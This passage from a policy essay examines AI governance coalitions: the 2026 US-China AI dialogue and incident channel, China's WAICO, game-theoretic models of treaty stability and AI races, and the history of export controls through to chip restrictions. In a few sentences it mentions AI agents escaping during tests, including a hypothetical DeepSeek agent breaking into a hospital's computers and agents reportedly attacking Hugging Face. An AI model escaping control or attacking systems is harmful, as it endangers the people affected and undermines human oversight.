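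Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The two governments can easily share this aim because it restrains terrorists and criminals more than it restrains either of them.

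On 16 September Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The United States and China held the first AI session of their new series that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed on a standing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

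Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement. In November Bessent confirmed that the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But as of 17 November, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

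The channel's usefulness will depend on these details. If an agent from DeepSeek escaped during a test and got into an American hospital's computers, would China have to warn Washington within an hour or within a week, and how much would it have to reveal about the model? In the commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round to cover such questions, as well as a common definition of serious risk and consequences for a side that fails to report. A 24 November article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still listed that round as due before the end of the month. In it, Gilad Abiri urged the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

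So far, this looks much like the narrow governance that Leicht predicted. But Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Bessent had described a new language model as "a step change" in power. It seems that a jump in capability can get the two governments to agree at least to talk before a disaster happens.

### Whether coalition-building got in the way

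Bessent says the talks are happening because the United States is ahead, which makes China want to discuss limits. If that is right, a coalition that keeps China behind makes a deal more likely. Fudan University disputes the size of that lead, noting that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It also reports that Beijing worries about tampering because of American conditions on chip sales, such as sending the chips through the United States for testing.

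The dates show only that coalition-building did not prevent talks. The dialogue had lapsed before Pax Silica existed and resumed five months after its launch. The agreement on an incident channel came three months after ten new partners joined. But around the time of the May summit, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. Beijing therefore faced pressure and received a concession at almost the same time, and either may have helped the talks.

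Beijing also hasn't yet had to respond to the coalition Amodei wants, since Pax Silica sets no safety rules. A group that denied China chips and also claimed the right to set global safety standards would provoke it much more, and the past year is little guide to how China would react.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building its own organisation while it talks to Washington. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

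The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter, to joint consultation and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no model tests, inspections or limits on developers. WAICO seems to have done little in public since the signing. Only about 15% of UN members have joined so far, so its membership is roughly as limited as that of its American counterparts.

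| Grouping | Dates | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | 29 states | Cooperation on AI and its governance |
| Pax Silica | Launched December 2025 | 7 signatories at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 states | Growth in preference to strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 states | Protection of technology supply chains |

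At least one state, Kazakhstan, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The overlap could be larger, because Xinhua names only six of WAICO's 29 founders. None of those six signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Does exclusion create rival blocs?

Critics of a democratic coalition often warn that countries left outside will form their own bloc, but the order of events doesn't support treating WAICO as proof. Li proposed WAICO five months before the launch of Pax Silica and eleven months before Amodei published his essay, so neither can have provoked the proposal. Going by dates alone, one could just as well argue that China's plan provoked Pax Silica, although China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth exports are a likelier cause.

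The argument is stronger if it starts in October 2022, when the United States began its broad controls on advanced chips for China. Washington tightened the controls a year later, and Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative the next day. China almost certainly prepared the initiative before the tightening, but it had known for a year that Washington meant to limit its access to chips. Exclusion from the chip trade probably strengthened China's wish for institutions that it could lead.

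China had other reasons too. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted WAICO while the United States skipped the leaders' session, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). There, American absence gave China an opening. Overall, the dates fit two powers with parallel ambitions better than they fit a Chinese reaction to a new American coalition.

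Smaller countries may join WAICO for more practical reasons. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva. Most other groups, they found, put safety first. A government that mainly wants computers and trained engineers has good reason to accept offers from both Shanghai and Washington, as Kazakhstan has done. Leicht's prediction that American disapproval would keep others away from a Chinese-led process looks too strong, at least for an organisation that requires little of its members.

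The rival-bloc argument could still prove right. If states that were refused chips under the certification plans turned to Chinese suppliers and wrote weaker rules through WAICO, exclusion would have created a bloc that matters for frontier AI.

### A club as the first step to a wide treaty

Coalition supporters such as Amodei reply that they want wide agreement too and disagree only about how to reach it. The ozone treaty of 1987 grew from about two dozen signatories to every country in the world.

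Some universalists accept much of this. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest that a "coalition of the willing" could start negotiations on a binding treaty, and they cite the landmine ban as evidence that middle powers can produce one without the largest military powers. Ryan likewise calls coordination among democracies a beginning. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when outsiders get a say. Any government that backed a total ban on mines could help write the landmine treaty, whereas a democratic AI coalition would admit others only after it had set the rules.

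Supporters of a US–China agreement think a gradual start makes sense only if China might eventually join. Ten more members with no frontier developers would add markets and perhaps data centres, but would not restrict what DeepSeek could train. A coalition that treats China as the adversary may also find it hard to change course later, because its members will have invested in staying ahead.

### What would change their minds

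To persuade sceptics, a US-led coalition would have to get a state that had no part in writing its rules to adopt them and admit inspectors. The UAE would be a useful first case, and China's acceptance would be close to proof that the rules can spread beyond the states that wrote them. Growth in membership alone is weak evidence, since Pax Silica more than tripled in size by requiring very little of its members.

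Brazil and South Korea adopted accounting standards that others had designed, which weakens the universalist claim that states won't reliably follow rules they had no part in writing. Universalists can fairly reply that a safety rule is more burdensome to follow than an accounting rule. Their best evidence would be a UN process that produced an inspection system both the United States and China accepted, but nothing under way at the UN is close to that.

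Leicht's argument would be seriously weakened if the United States or China let the other's experts check a large training run before a disaster forced it to. Supporters of a US–China treaty would then have their first real evidence that one could work. The incident channel offers an easier test in the meantime. Washington and Beijing could agree on which events they must report and how quickly, and the next serious escape by an AI agent would then show whether the government responsible notifies the other.

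## How small a coalition can be and still gain from acting

A coalition that leaves out DeepSeek or OpenAI could still make the world somewhat safer. But it might not last, because each member would be tempted to leave and free-ride on the others. Economists have studied this problem in climate treaties since the early 1990s.

### Barrett's model

No world government exists to force states to keep treaties, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines treaties that states would keep out of self-interest. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

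Suppose ten equal states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers. Restraint costs a state $3.5 billion a year and gives every state, including itself, a benefit worth $1 billion a year. A state that acts alone loses $2.5 billion. If several act together, each member gets $1 billion for every state in the coalition, minus its own cost of $3.5 billion. Outsiders get the same $1 billion per member and pay nothing.

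| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none left | 65 |

The smallest group that gains from acting has four members, and it is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose money by continuing, so they would stop too, and the member that left would lose its gain of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 4 for free and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. A group of five is unstable because any member could raise its gain from 1.5 to 4 by leaving while the other four continue.

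The four members produce a total gain of 26, compared with 65 if all ten states cooperated. Of that 26, 24 goes to the six states that did nothing.

Threatening to end the treaty if anyone leaves would not keep all ten states in. If one left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by carrying on, so nobody would believe the threat. Barrett also modelled states that interact repeatedly, excluding threats that the punishers would later want to renegotiate. Agreements still achieved little when many countries were involved.

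A lower cost of restraint can make the outcome worse. At a cost of 1.5, two states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the other eight free-ride and the total gain is 17 out of a possible 85. In this model, a coalition is large only when there is little to gain from it. At a cost of 9.5, all ten states have to take part and do, but together they gain only 5.

The example assumes that the states are equal, choose once, know all the costs and benefits, and can't pay one another to join. It also assumes that only one coalition can form and that outsiders carry on as before, though in reality they might take the business that members turn away. In Barrett's own model, states also choose how much to do, but here they choose only yes or no.

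A penalty on outsiders can make full membership stable. A state that leaves while the others carry on gains 2.5, because it avoids a burden of 3.5 but loses a benefit of 1. If the others can impose a penalty above 2.5, a state that leaves the full group gets less than the 6.5 it had as a member. For AI, the penalty coalition supporters usually have in mind is the loss of access to advanced chips.

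However, a penalty may be weak while the club is small. Suppose each member can lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5 by refusing to trade with it. Four members can impose a total penalty of only 2, which is too little to attract a fifth, but six can impose 3, which is enough to make every outsider prefer to join. A coalition that starts below this tipping point stays small, even though the same penalty per member would hold all ten together.

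### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea of a penalty using estimates for the world economy, divided into 15 regions. Club members had to price carbon emissions at or above a target and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. He combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with 11 tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer searched for a club that no group of regions would want to leave or join.

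| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $12.50 | About 2–3% or more | 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | About 2–3% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average, with no stable club |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average, with no stable club |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

Without a tariff, no country joined. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and every simulation ended with no members. With a $25 target and the other rich countries already in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if there were a 4% tariff.

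The club failed at $100 because a higher target makes joining more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one, because so few regions joined. The same would probably apply to AI. A penalty large enough to make a state accept incident reporting could be far too small to make it accept a year's pause in training.

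Regions that emit a lot of carbon relative to their income stayed out most often. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time, the United States 70%, China 63% and South Africa 45%. A club for AI rules would need the United States and China most, but they would be the hardest to attract because they have the most to give up.

Larger states also have more reason to act. In a simplified model without penalties, Nordhaus found that a state acting alone would cut emissions in proportion to its share of the world economy, because it counts only its own damage. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, therefore has much more reason to act than one of Barrett's ten equal states. When states of different sizes formed coalitions in this model, they paired off, the largest with the second largest. For AI that would mean the United States and China, though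 the model leaves out military rivalry.

Nordhaus ruled out side payments because they can make a club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and any two can decide, two can take 110 each and leave the third 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, so no division lasts. Plans to share computing power or profits among AI club members could run into the same problem.

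Two of his assumptions make clubs look easier than they are. He assumes that a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses income. He also assumes that the world first agrees to prohibit outsiders from retaliating, which seems unlikely if the outsider is China.

Later models of the same kind differ on how well clubs work. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* finds that a club could achieve between 33% and 68% of the best possible cut in carbon, depending on whether the EU founds it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. All countries eventually join in each case, so the choice of founders affects the size of the cut but not the final membership. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club leaves out four fossil-fuel producers and combines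 a $110 carbon tax with a 50% tariff on outsiders, five times the highest rate Nordhaus tried.

### When outsiders retaliate

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) assumes that outsiders can answer a club's tariff with one of their own. A world with no club is then always stable, because the first country to join would start a trade war with all the others. A club of every country can also be stable if each member values free trade more than free-riding. But a country gains from joining only if more than half of the others join, so a government that thinks each of them is as likely to join as not will do better by staying out.

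Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, reached a similar result. If a club faced retaliation for its tariffs, it was less attractive to its members than a club without tariffs, unless it was above a certain size, in which case the tariffs helped hold it together. Altiorem, an online library of sustainable finance research, reports in its summary of their published study that only clubs with more than half of the world's GDP stayed stable under retaliation. Stable clubs cut emissions by 0.6–1.4% without sanctions and by 6.8–25.8% with them, although the trade war could cancel the economic benefit. In their own summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider write that Europe and the United States were both indispensable.

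Given these results, a club of middle powers should not begin with penalties. A US-led club might be large enough to use them, but probably only if Europe also imposed penalties rather than just signing the declaration. The threshold of half the world's GDP comes from a model of trade in ordinary goods, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the chip industry an AI club would need.

### Clubs in the laboratory

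Economists can't rerun a treaty under different rules, but they can use games to compare the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, a student could keep a card worth 5 to them or hand it in and give 2 to everyone in the group. The group earned the most if everyone handed in their card, but each student earned the most by keeping theirs while the others handed theirs in.

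Every five rounds, the students voted on whether to link the cards to trade. Under the link, those who handed in a card traded freely with one another but fought a trade war with those who didn't. In some groups, one vote was enough to introduce the link, and everyone could still keep their card. In others, the link needed three or four votes, and those who voted for it had to hand in their cards if it passed. The value of trade also varied between groups.

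| Voting rule | Value of trade | Groups choosing the link, first vote | Cards handed in by those groups | Groups choosing the link, last vote | Cards handed in by those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | High | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Majority, binding | High | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| One vote | Low | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Majority, binding | Low | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

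Groups that chose no link after the last vote handed in only 17–36% of their cards, so the threat of losing trade worked well when enough students expected it to. The single-vote rule led more groups to try the link early, but many of them failed to cooperate, especially when trade was worth little. In 15 of 18 failures, the group kept failing or gave up the link.

A binding majority took longer to arrange but was much safer. Governments can copy it by writing a treaty that takes effect only after a set number of states have joined, as with the ozone treaty. An AI club could delay its penalties until, say, all five countries that supply the chip industry had ratified.

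*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a harsher experiment. In it, 315 students in Bologna played 30 rounds in groups of three, each made up of one small, one medium and one large "country". Those who chose the treaty promised to contribute if at least one other player chose it too, and to punish anyone who didn't contribute. Punishers lost 1 point per target, and the target could retaliate. Each punishment took 8 points from a small country, 5 from a medium one and 2 from a large one.

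Players cooperated more with the club than in a game of purely voluntary contributions, but they were no better off overall, presumably because punishment used up the gains. Students playing for a few euros are poor stand-ins for governments, which have armies and face elections. Still, the design captures the important fact that the countries with the most frontier AI developers are also the hardest to punish.

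### Why AI may differ from climate change

A ton of carbon saved in Canada does as much good as a ton saved in India, so every country's effort counts. Some AI harms also fall as total effort rises. If four of five developers stop their models from writing scam emails, victims will probably get fewer of them. Other harms can be caused by a single developer. If four companies refuse to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and the fifth publishes one, the four refusals achieve little beyond a delay.

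Accidents are somewhere between the two. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one accident is 9.6% a year.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If four of them form a coalition and cut their risk to 0.5% each, the total annual risk falls from about 10% to about 4% (1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.98). Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 64% to 33%. The coalition greatly reduces the risk without the fifth developer, although that developer now accounts for half of what remains.

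But the coalition's rules may drive customers who dislike delays to the fifth developer, followed by investors and some of the researchers. That developer then trains more models with less testing. If this leakage raises its risk to 8%, the total risk is 9.8% (1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.92), which is slightly higher than before the coalition formed, even though the four members paid for precautions.

The break-even point in this example is a risk of 7.8%, so leakage would have to make the outsider almost four times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If the outsider had instead been the most careless developer, with a starting risk of 6%, the break-even point would be 11.5%, less than double that risk. A coalition therefore needs to worry most about leakage to developers that are already careless and have the compute to expand.

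A coalition can also lead outsiders to reduce their risk. If the fifth developer copied some of the coalition's safety methods without joining and cut its own risk to 1%, the total would fall to 3%. The ten-state example has neither effect, because its outsiders never change what they do.

Nordhaus left catastrophes out of his model too, but noted that if damage became unlimited beyond some level of emissions, several different groups of countries could keep the world below that level. Such a group might survive one country leaving, but not several countries leaving and joining at once.

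### What models of AI races add

A coalition's restraint might also make an outsider less dangerous, because a developer with fewer rivals close behind has less reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. This gives some support to partial agreements, since four developers who stop racing one another leave fewer competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

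Other models give more pessimistic results when a coalition leaves anyone out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) study developers who would all suffer from a disaster, whoever caused it. In an invented example, a new AI system is worth $50 billion, of which the leader gets 80% and the follower 20%. Building it costs the leader $10 billion. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $500 billion and leave neither with any of the system's value.

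The leader's expected loss is 24 and the follower's is 41. Both would be better off if nobody built the system. But a developer who is sure that someone will build it prefers to lead, because leading reduces its expected loss by 17. The leader and the follower face the same danger, so the danger doesn't affect which role the developer prefers. Doubling the harm from a disaster to 1,000, for example, increases both expected losses but leaves the difference at 17.

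This puts a coalition at a disadvantage if it pauses while a capable outsider carries on, because its members become the followers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the result also holds with more than two racers. Warning governments about the danger won't be enough to stop such a race if each expects someone else to go ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A developer has a selfish reason to stop if stopping makes a disaster less likely, but that reason is much weaker if a rival will build the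 same system a few months later. The best Chinese developers appear to be only months behind, so a long pause would probably have to include them. A coalition could probably adopt better testing without them, provided the testing takes members little time.

The effect of openness on risk can depend on whether developers have an agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about one another's progress take greater risks, because a team that is slightly behind can see that it might win by cutting corners. Once developers have an agreement, however, they can use the same knowledge to check whether their rivals are keeping their word. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Developers who share capability results should therefore agree at the same time on how they will respond to those results.

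According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, cheating is easier to notice in a small group, but members still bear the cost of negotiating and checking each deal. Five developers checking one another in pairs would need ten separate arrangements, so even a small club has good reason to use a common inspector.

### Whether more members mean weaker rules

If leakage is the main danger, a coalition should have as many members as possible. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the classic case against this in the 1990s. They argued that states comply with many treaties because the treaties require little more than those states would have done anyway. A treaty that must suit many governments has to be acceptable to the least willing. They therefore preferred to start with the most committed states and admit others later, once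 the rules were strict.

Suppose Britain would accept at most twelve weeks of testing before a company releases a frontier model, Japan eight and Brazil two. If every member of a coalition must agree on one figure, Britain and Japan would settle on eight weeks, and adding Brazil would bring it down to two.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this trade-off depends on making every member follow an identical policy. If members can set their policies at different levels, Britain can keep its twelve weeks, Japan its eight and Brazil its two. Brazil's membership then adds to the agreement without lowering the other members' commitments. Gilligan showed that the trade-off disappears for a broad class of such problems.

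Gilligan's answer works well for AI harms that shrink as total effort grows. Members could pay different amounts into a fund for safety research, for example. His answer works badly when a company can choose where to operate. A developer could release its model first in Brazil after two weeks, and people everywhere would soon be using it. Members therefore need a common minimum for tests before release, and the argument of Downs and colleagues applies.

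Only some aspects of a strict agreement discourage states from joining. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased it. A coalition might therefore gain members by helping them set up testing institutes, without dropping inspections.

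Research on trade and climate agreements gives some support for starting small. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states reach shallower trade deals at first because they want different things, but that this trade-off should disappear in later agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partly. It also finds that broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones. This second finding weighs against the hope that a loose declaration will gradually develop into strict rules, though a model of climate treaties can't settle the question for AI.

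States can also form coalitions of different sizes for different problems. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that governments would impose severe trade penalties or that other countries would accept them as legitimate. He recommended separate but linked treaties for different greenhouse gases, so that each could have its own method of enforcement. For AI, thirty states might agree to report incidents while the United States and China negotiated a limit on training. The reporting would continue even if those negotiations failed.

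## Whether a few suppliers can withhold what outsiders need

A club can punish outsiders only if it controls something they need. Most plans for an AI coalition assume it would, because its members could refuse to sell advanced chips to states that reject the rules. The threat won't work if outsiders can get the chips through a third country or learn to make their own. Western governments have withheld technology since 1950, first from the Soviet bloc, then from states that wanted nuclear weapons and missiles, and since 2022 from Chinese AI developers. Most of these efforts aimed to slow the other side down, and there is much less evidence about whether withholding technology can get a state to accept rules.

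### CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It had seven members at first (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) and 17 by the end. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A British company that wanted to sell a banned computer to Moscow needed every member to approve an exception.

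CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish members that ignored its decisions, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. At first it relied on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The United States threatened by law to end aid to allies that sold banned goods, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. According to a State Department document from the 1950s, most allied governments thought the controls weakened Soviet power too little to justify the lost business.

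The controls then loosened. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which had a reputation for being the strictest, made about half the requests for exceptions, probably because its companies led the world in computers. Economists who compared trade across the Iron Curtain with trade inside each bloc estimated that the barrier was equivalent to a 48% tariff at its peak, and found that it fell sharply from the late 1950s.

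CoCom lasted until 1994, long after losing American aid had stopped being a serious threat, probably because its members all feared the Soviet Union. An AI coalition would need a similar fear to hold it together, but members such as Singapore and the UAE do a lot of business with China and may not fear it as Washington does.

### What CoCom did to Soviet computing

By 1990 the Soviet Union was at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), whose panel had access to classified intelligence. The panel reported that the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies, up from 13 four years earlier. Either a successful embargo or a badly run economy would produce that pattern.

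People who have tried to separate the effects of export controls and the Soviet economy mostly blame the economy for the country's lag in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) pointed to production quotas, managers with no reason to take risks, and design institutes that drew up machines the factories couldn't build. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the agency estimated a year later that Soviet chips were eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. Merton, an American diplomat, also writes that years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, many stood unused and 85% of design offices still copied their drawings by hand.

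Washington relaxed its export controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, which offers a rough test of their effect. If the controls had been the main cause of the Soviet lag, the lag should have narrowed in the 1970s, but Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) point out in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that it didn't. They also report that earlier studies designed to measure the effect found no substantial evidence of one. The test is rough because even the relaxed rules still covered the most powerful computers.

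Galeev and Sastry argue in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" despite its leaks. They describe a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. This reflected bad management, but scarcity made it more damaging. CoCom probably widened a technological gap with the West that would have existed anyway, though nobody has shown by how much.

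According to the National Academies, most successful Soviet purchases by 1990 were either goods re-exported from countries outside CoCom or legal sales in those countries. The most notorious leak, however, came from members. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union $17 million of machine tools, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. A chip embargo can survive far more small leaks than CoCom could, because a frontier training run takes many thousands of chips, while a few machine tools were enough to make the propellers.

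In other ways China is a much harder target than the Soviet Union was. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes that the controls on the Soviet Union were easier to enforce because it had isolated itself. China sells electronics worldwide, can retaliate by withholding rare earths, and has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, as Galeev and Sastry point out.

### Nuclear and missile suppliers

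Three later clubs have more members than CoCom did, and some of those members are rivals.

| Club | Dates | Members | How it decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 at the end | Unanimity, even for single exceptions | Each member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | 48 | Consensus | Each member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 | Consensus | Each member, plus US sanctions on foreign firms |
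| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 | Consensus on lists, but each state decides its own sales | Each member |

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection before they can buy a reactor or fuel. If a member refuses to sell a dual-use item such as a precision lathe, the others are supposed to consult it before making the same sale.

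Refusing to supply nuclear technology probably delays a determined state without stopping it, which would reconcile two studies that seem to conflict. In a 2009 statistical comparison of countries, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that those that had received sensitive help, such as an enrichment plant, were more likely to build a bomb. That suggests that withholding help works, although suppliers may have helped states that were already determined to succeed. In a 2014 history of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the physicist R. Scott Kemp concluded that many states could build simple ones without foreign help. Pakistan relied on designs stolen from the Netherlands and on parts from European companies, and its chief supplier, A.Q. Khan, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

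*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, and proposes similar controls on AI chips. Belfield found that far fewer companies make these chips than make nuclear goods, so in that respect chips should be easier to control. But most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every large economy wants AI. The small number of nuclear-armed countries is therefore weak evidence that export controls work.

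The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict the spread of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Its clearest success was against the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with help from European companies. The project collapsed around 1990 after governments cut off its suppliers, although American pressure and Argentina's lack of money also contributed. But North Korea, which never joined the regime, alone undid much of its work by selling missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry reviewed the world's missile programmes country by country and concluded in 2003 that the regime had helped to end some and had only slowed others.

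### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. Russia was a founding member. Experts from the member states propose changes to the control lists each year, and a change takes effect only if every member government accepts it. Each government then decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

CoCom's unanimity rule let any member stop another's sale of a banned computer, whereas Wassenaar's lets any member keep a new technology off the control list. No Wassenaar member can stop another's sale. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the lists. Russia has had an obvious reason to do so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because those same governments are trying to keep advanced technology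 from its army.

The other members have responded by acting outside Wassenaar. In 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and several others put nearly identical controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology into their own laws. The American version lets companies export most of these items to countries with equivalent controls without a licence, so a government that copies the rule gets easier access to American exports. The EU added similar items to its common list in 2025.

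The same freedom lets a government weaken controls. In 2020, after members of the missile regime failed to agree on looser limits for large drones, the United States reinterpreted the rules for its own exports.

An AI club that included China and required consensus would give Beijing a veto, as Russia has in Wassenaar. Majority voting would avoid that, but China would be very unlikely to obey a limit on training after losing the vote.

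### Three chokepoints in AI chips

A leading AI chip requires a design, a factory that can make it, and lithography machines for that factory. American companies lead in chip design and design software, TSMC dominates production, and ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. In 2020 the US government stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

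On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further, requiring licences to sell China the equipment needed to make advanced chips, or AI chips above a performance threshold. Officials would normally refuse these licences. The threshold combined a chip's calculating speed with how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, which startled American investors in early 2025.

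The United States closed that gap in October 2023. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in any country under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that Chinese companies will keep buying whatever falls just below each new threshold.

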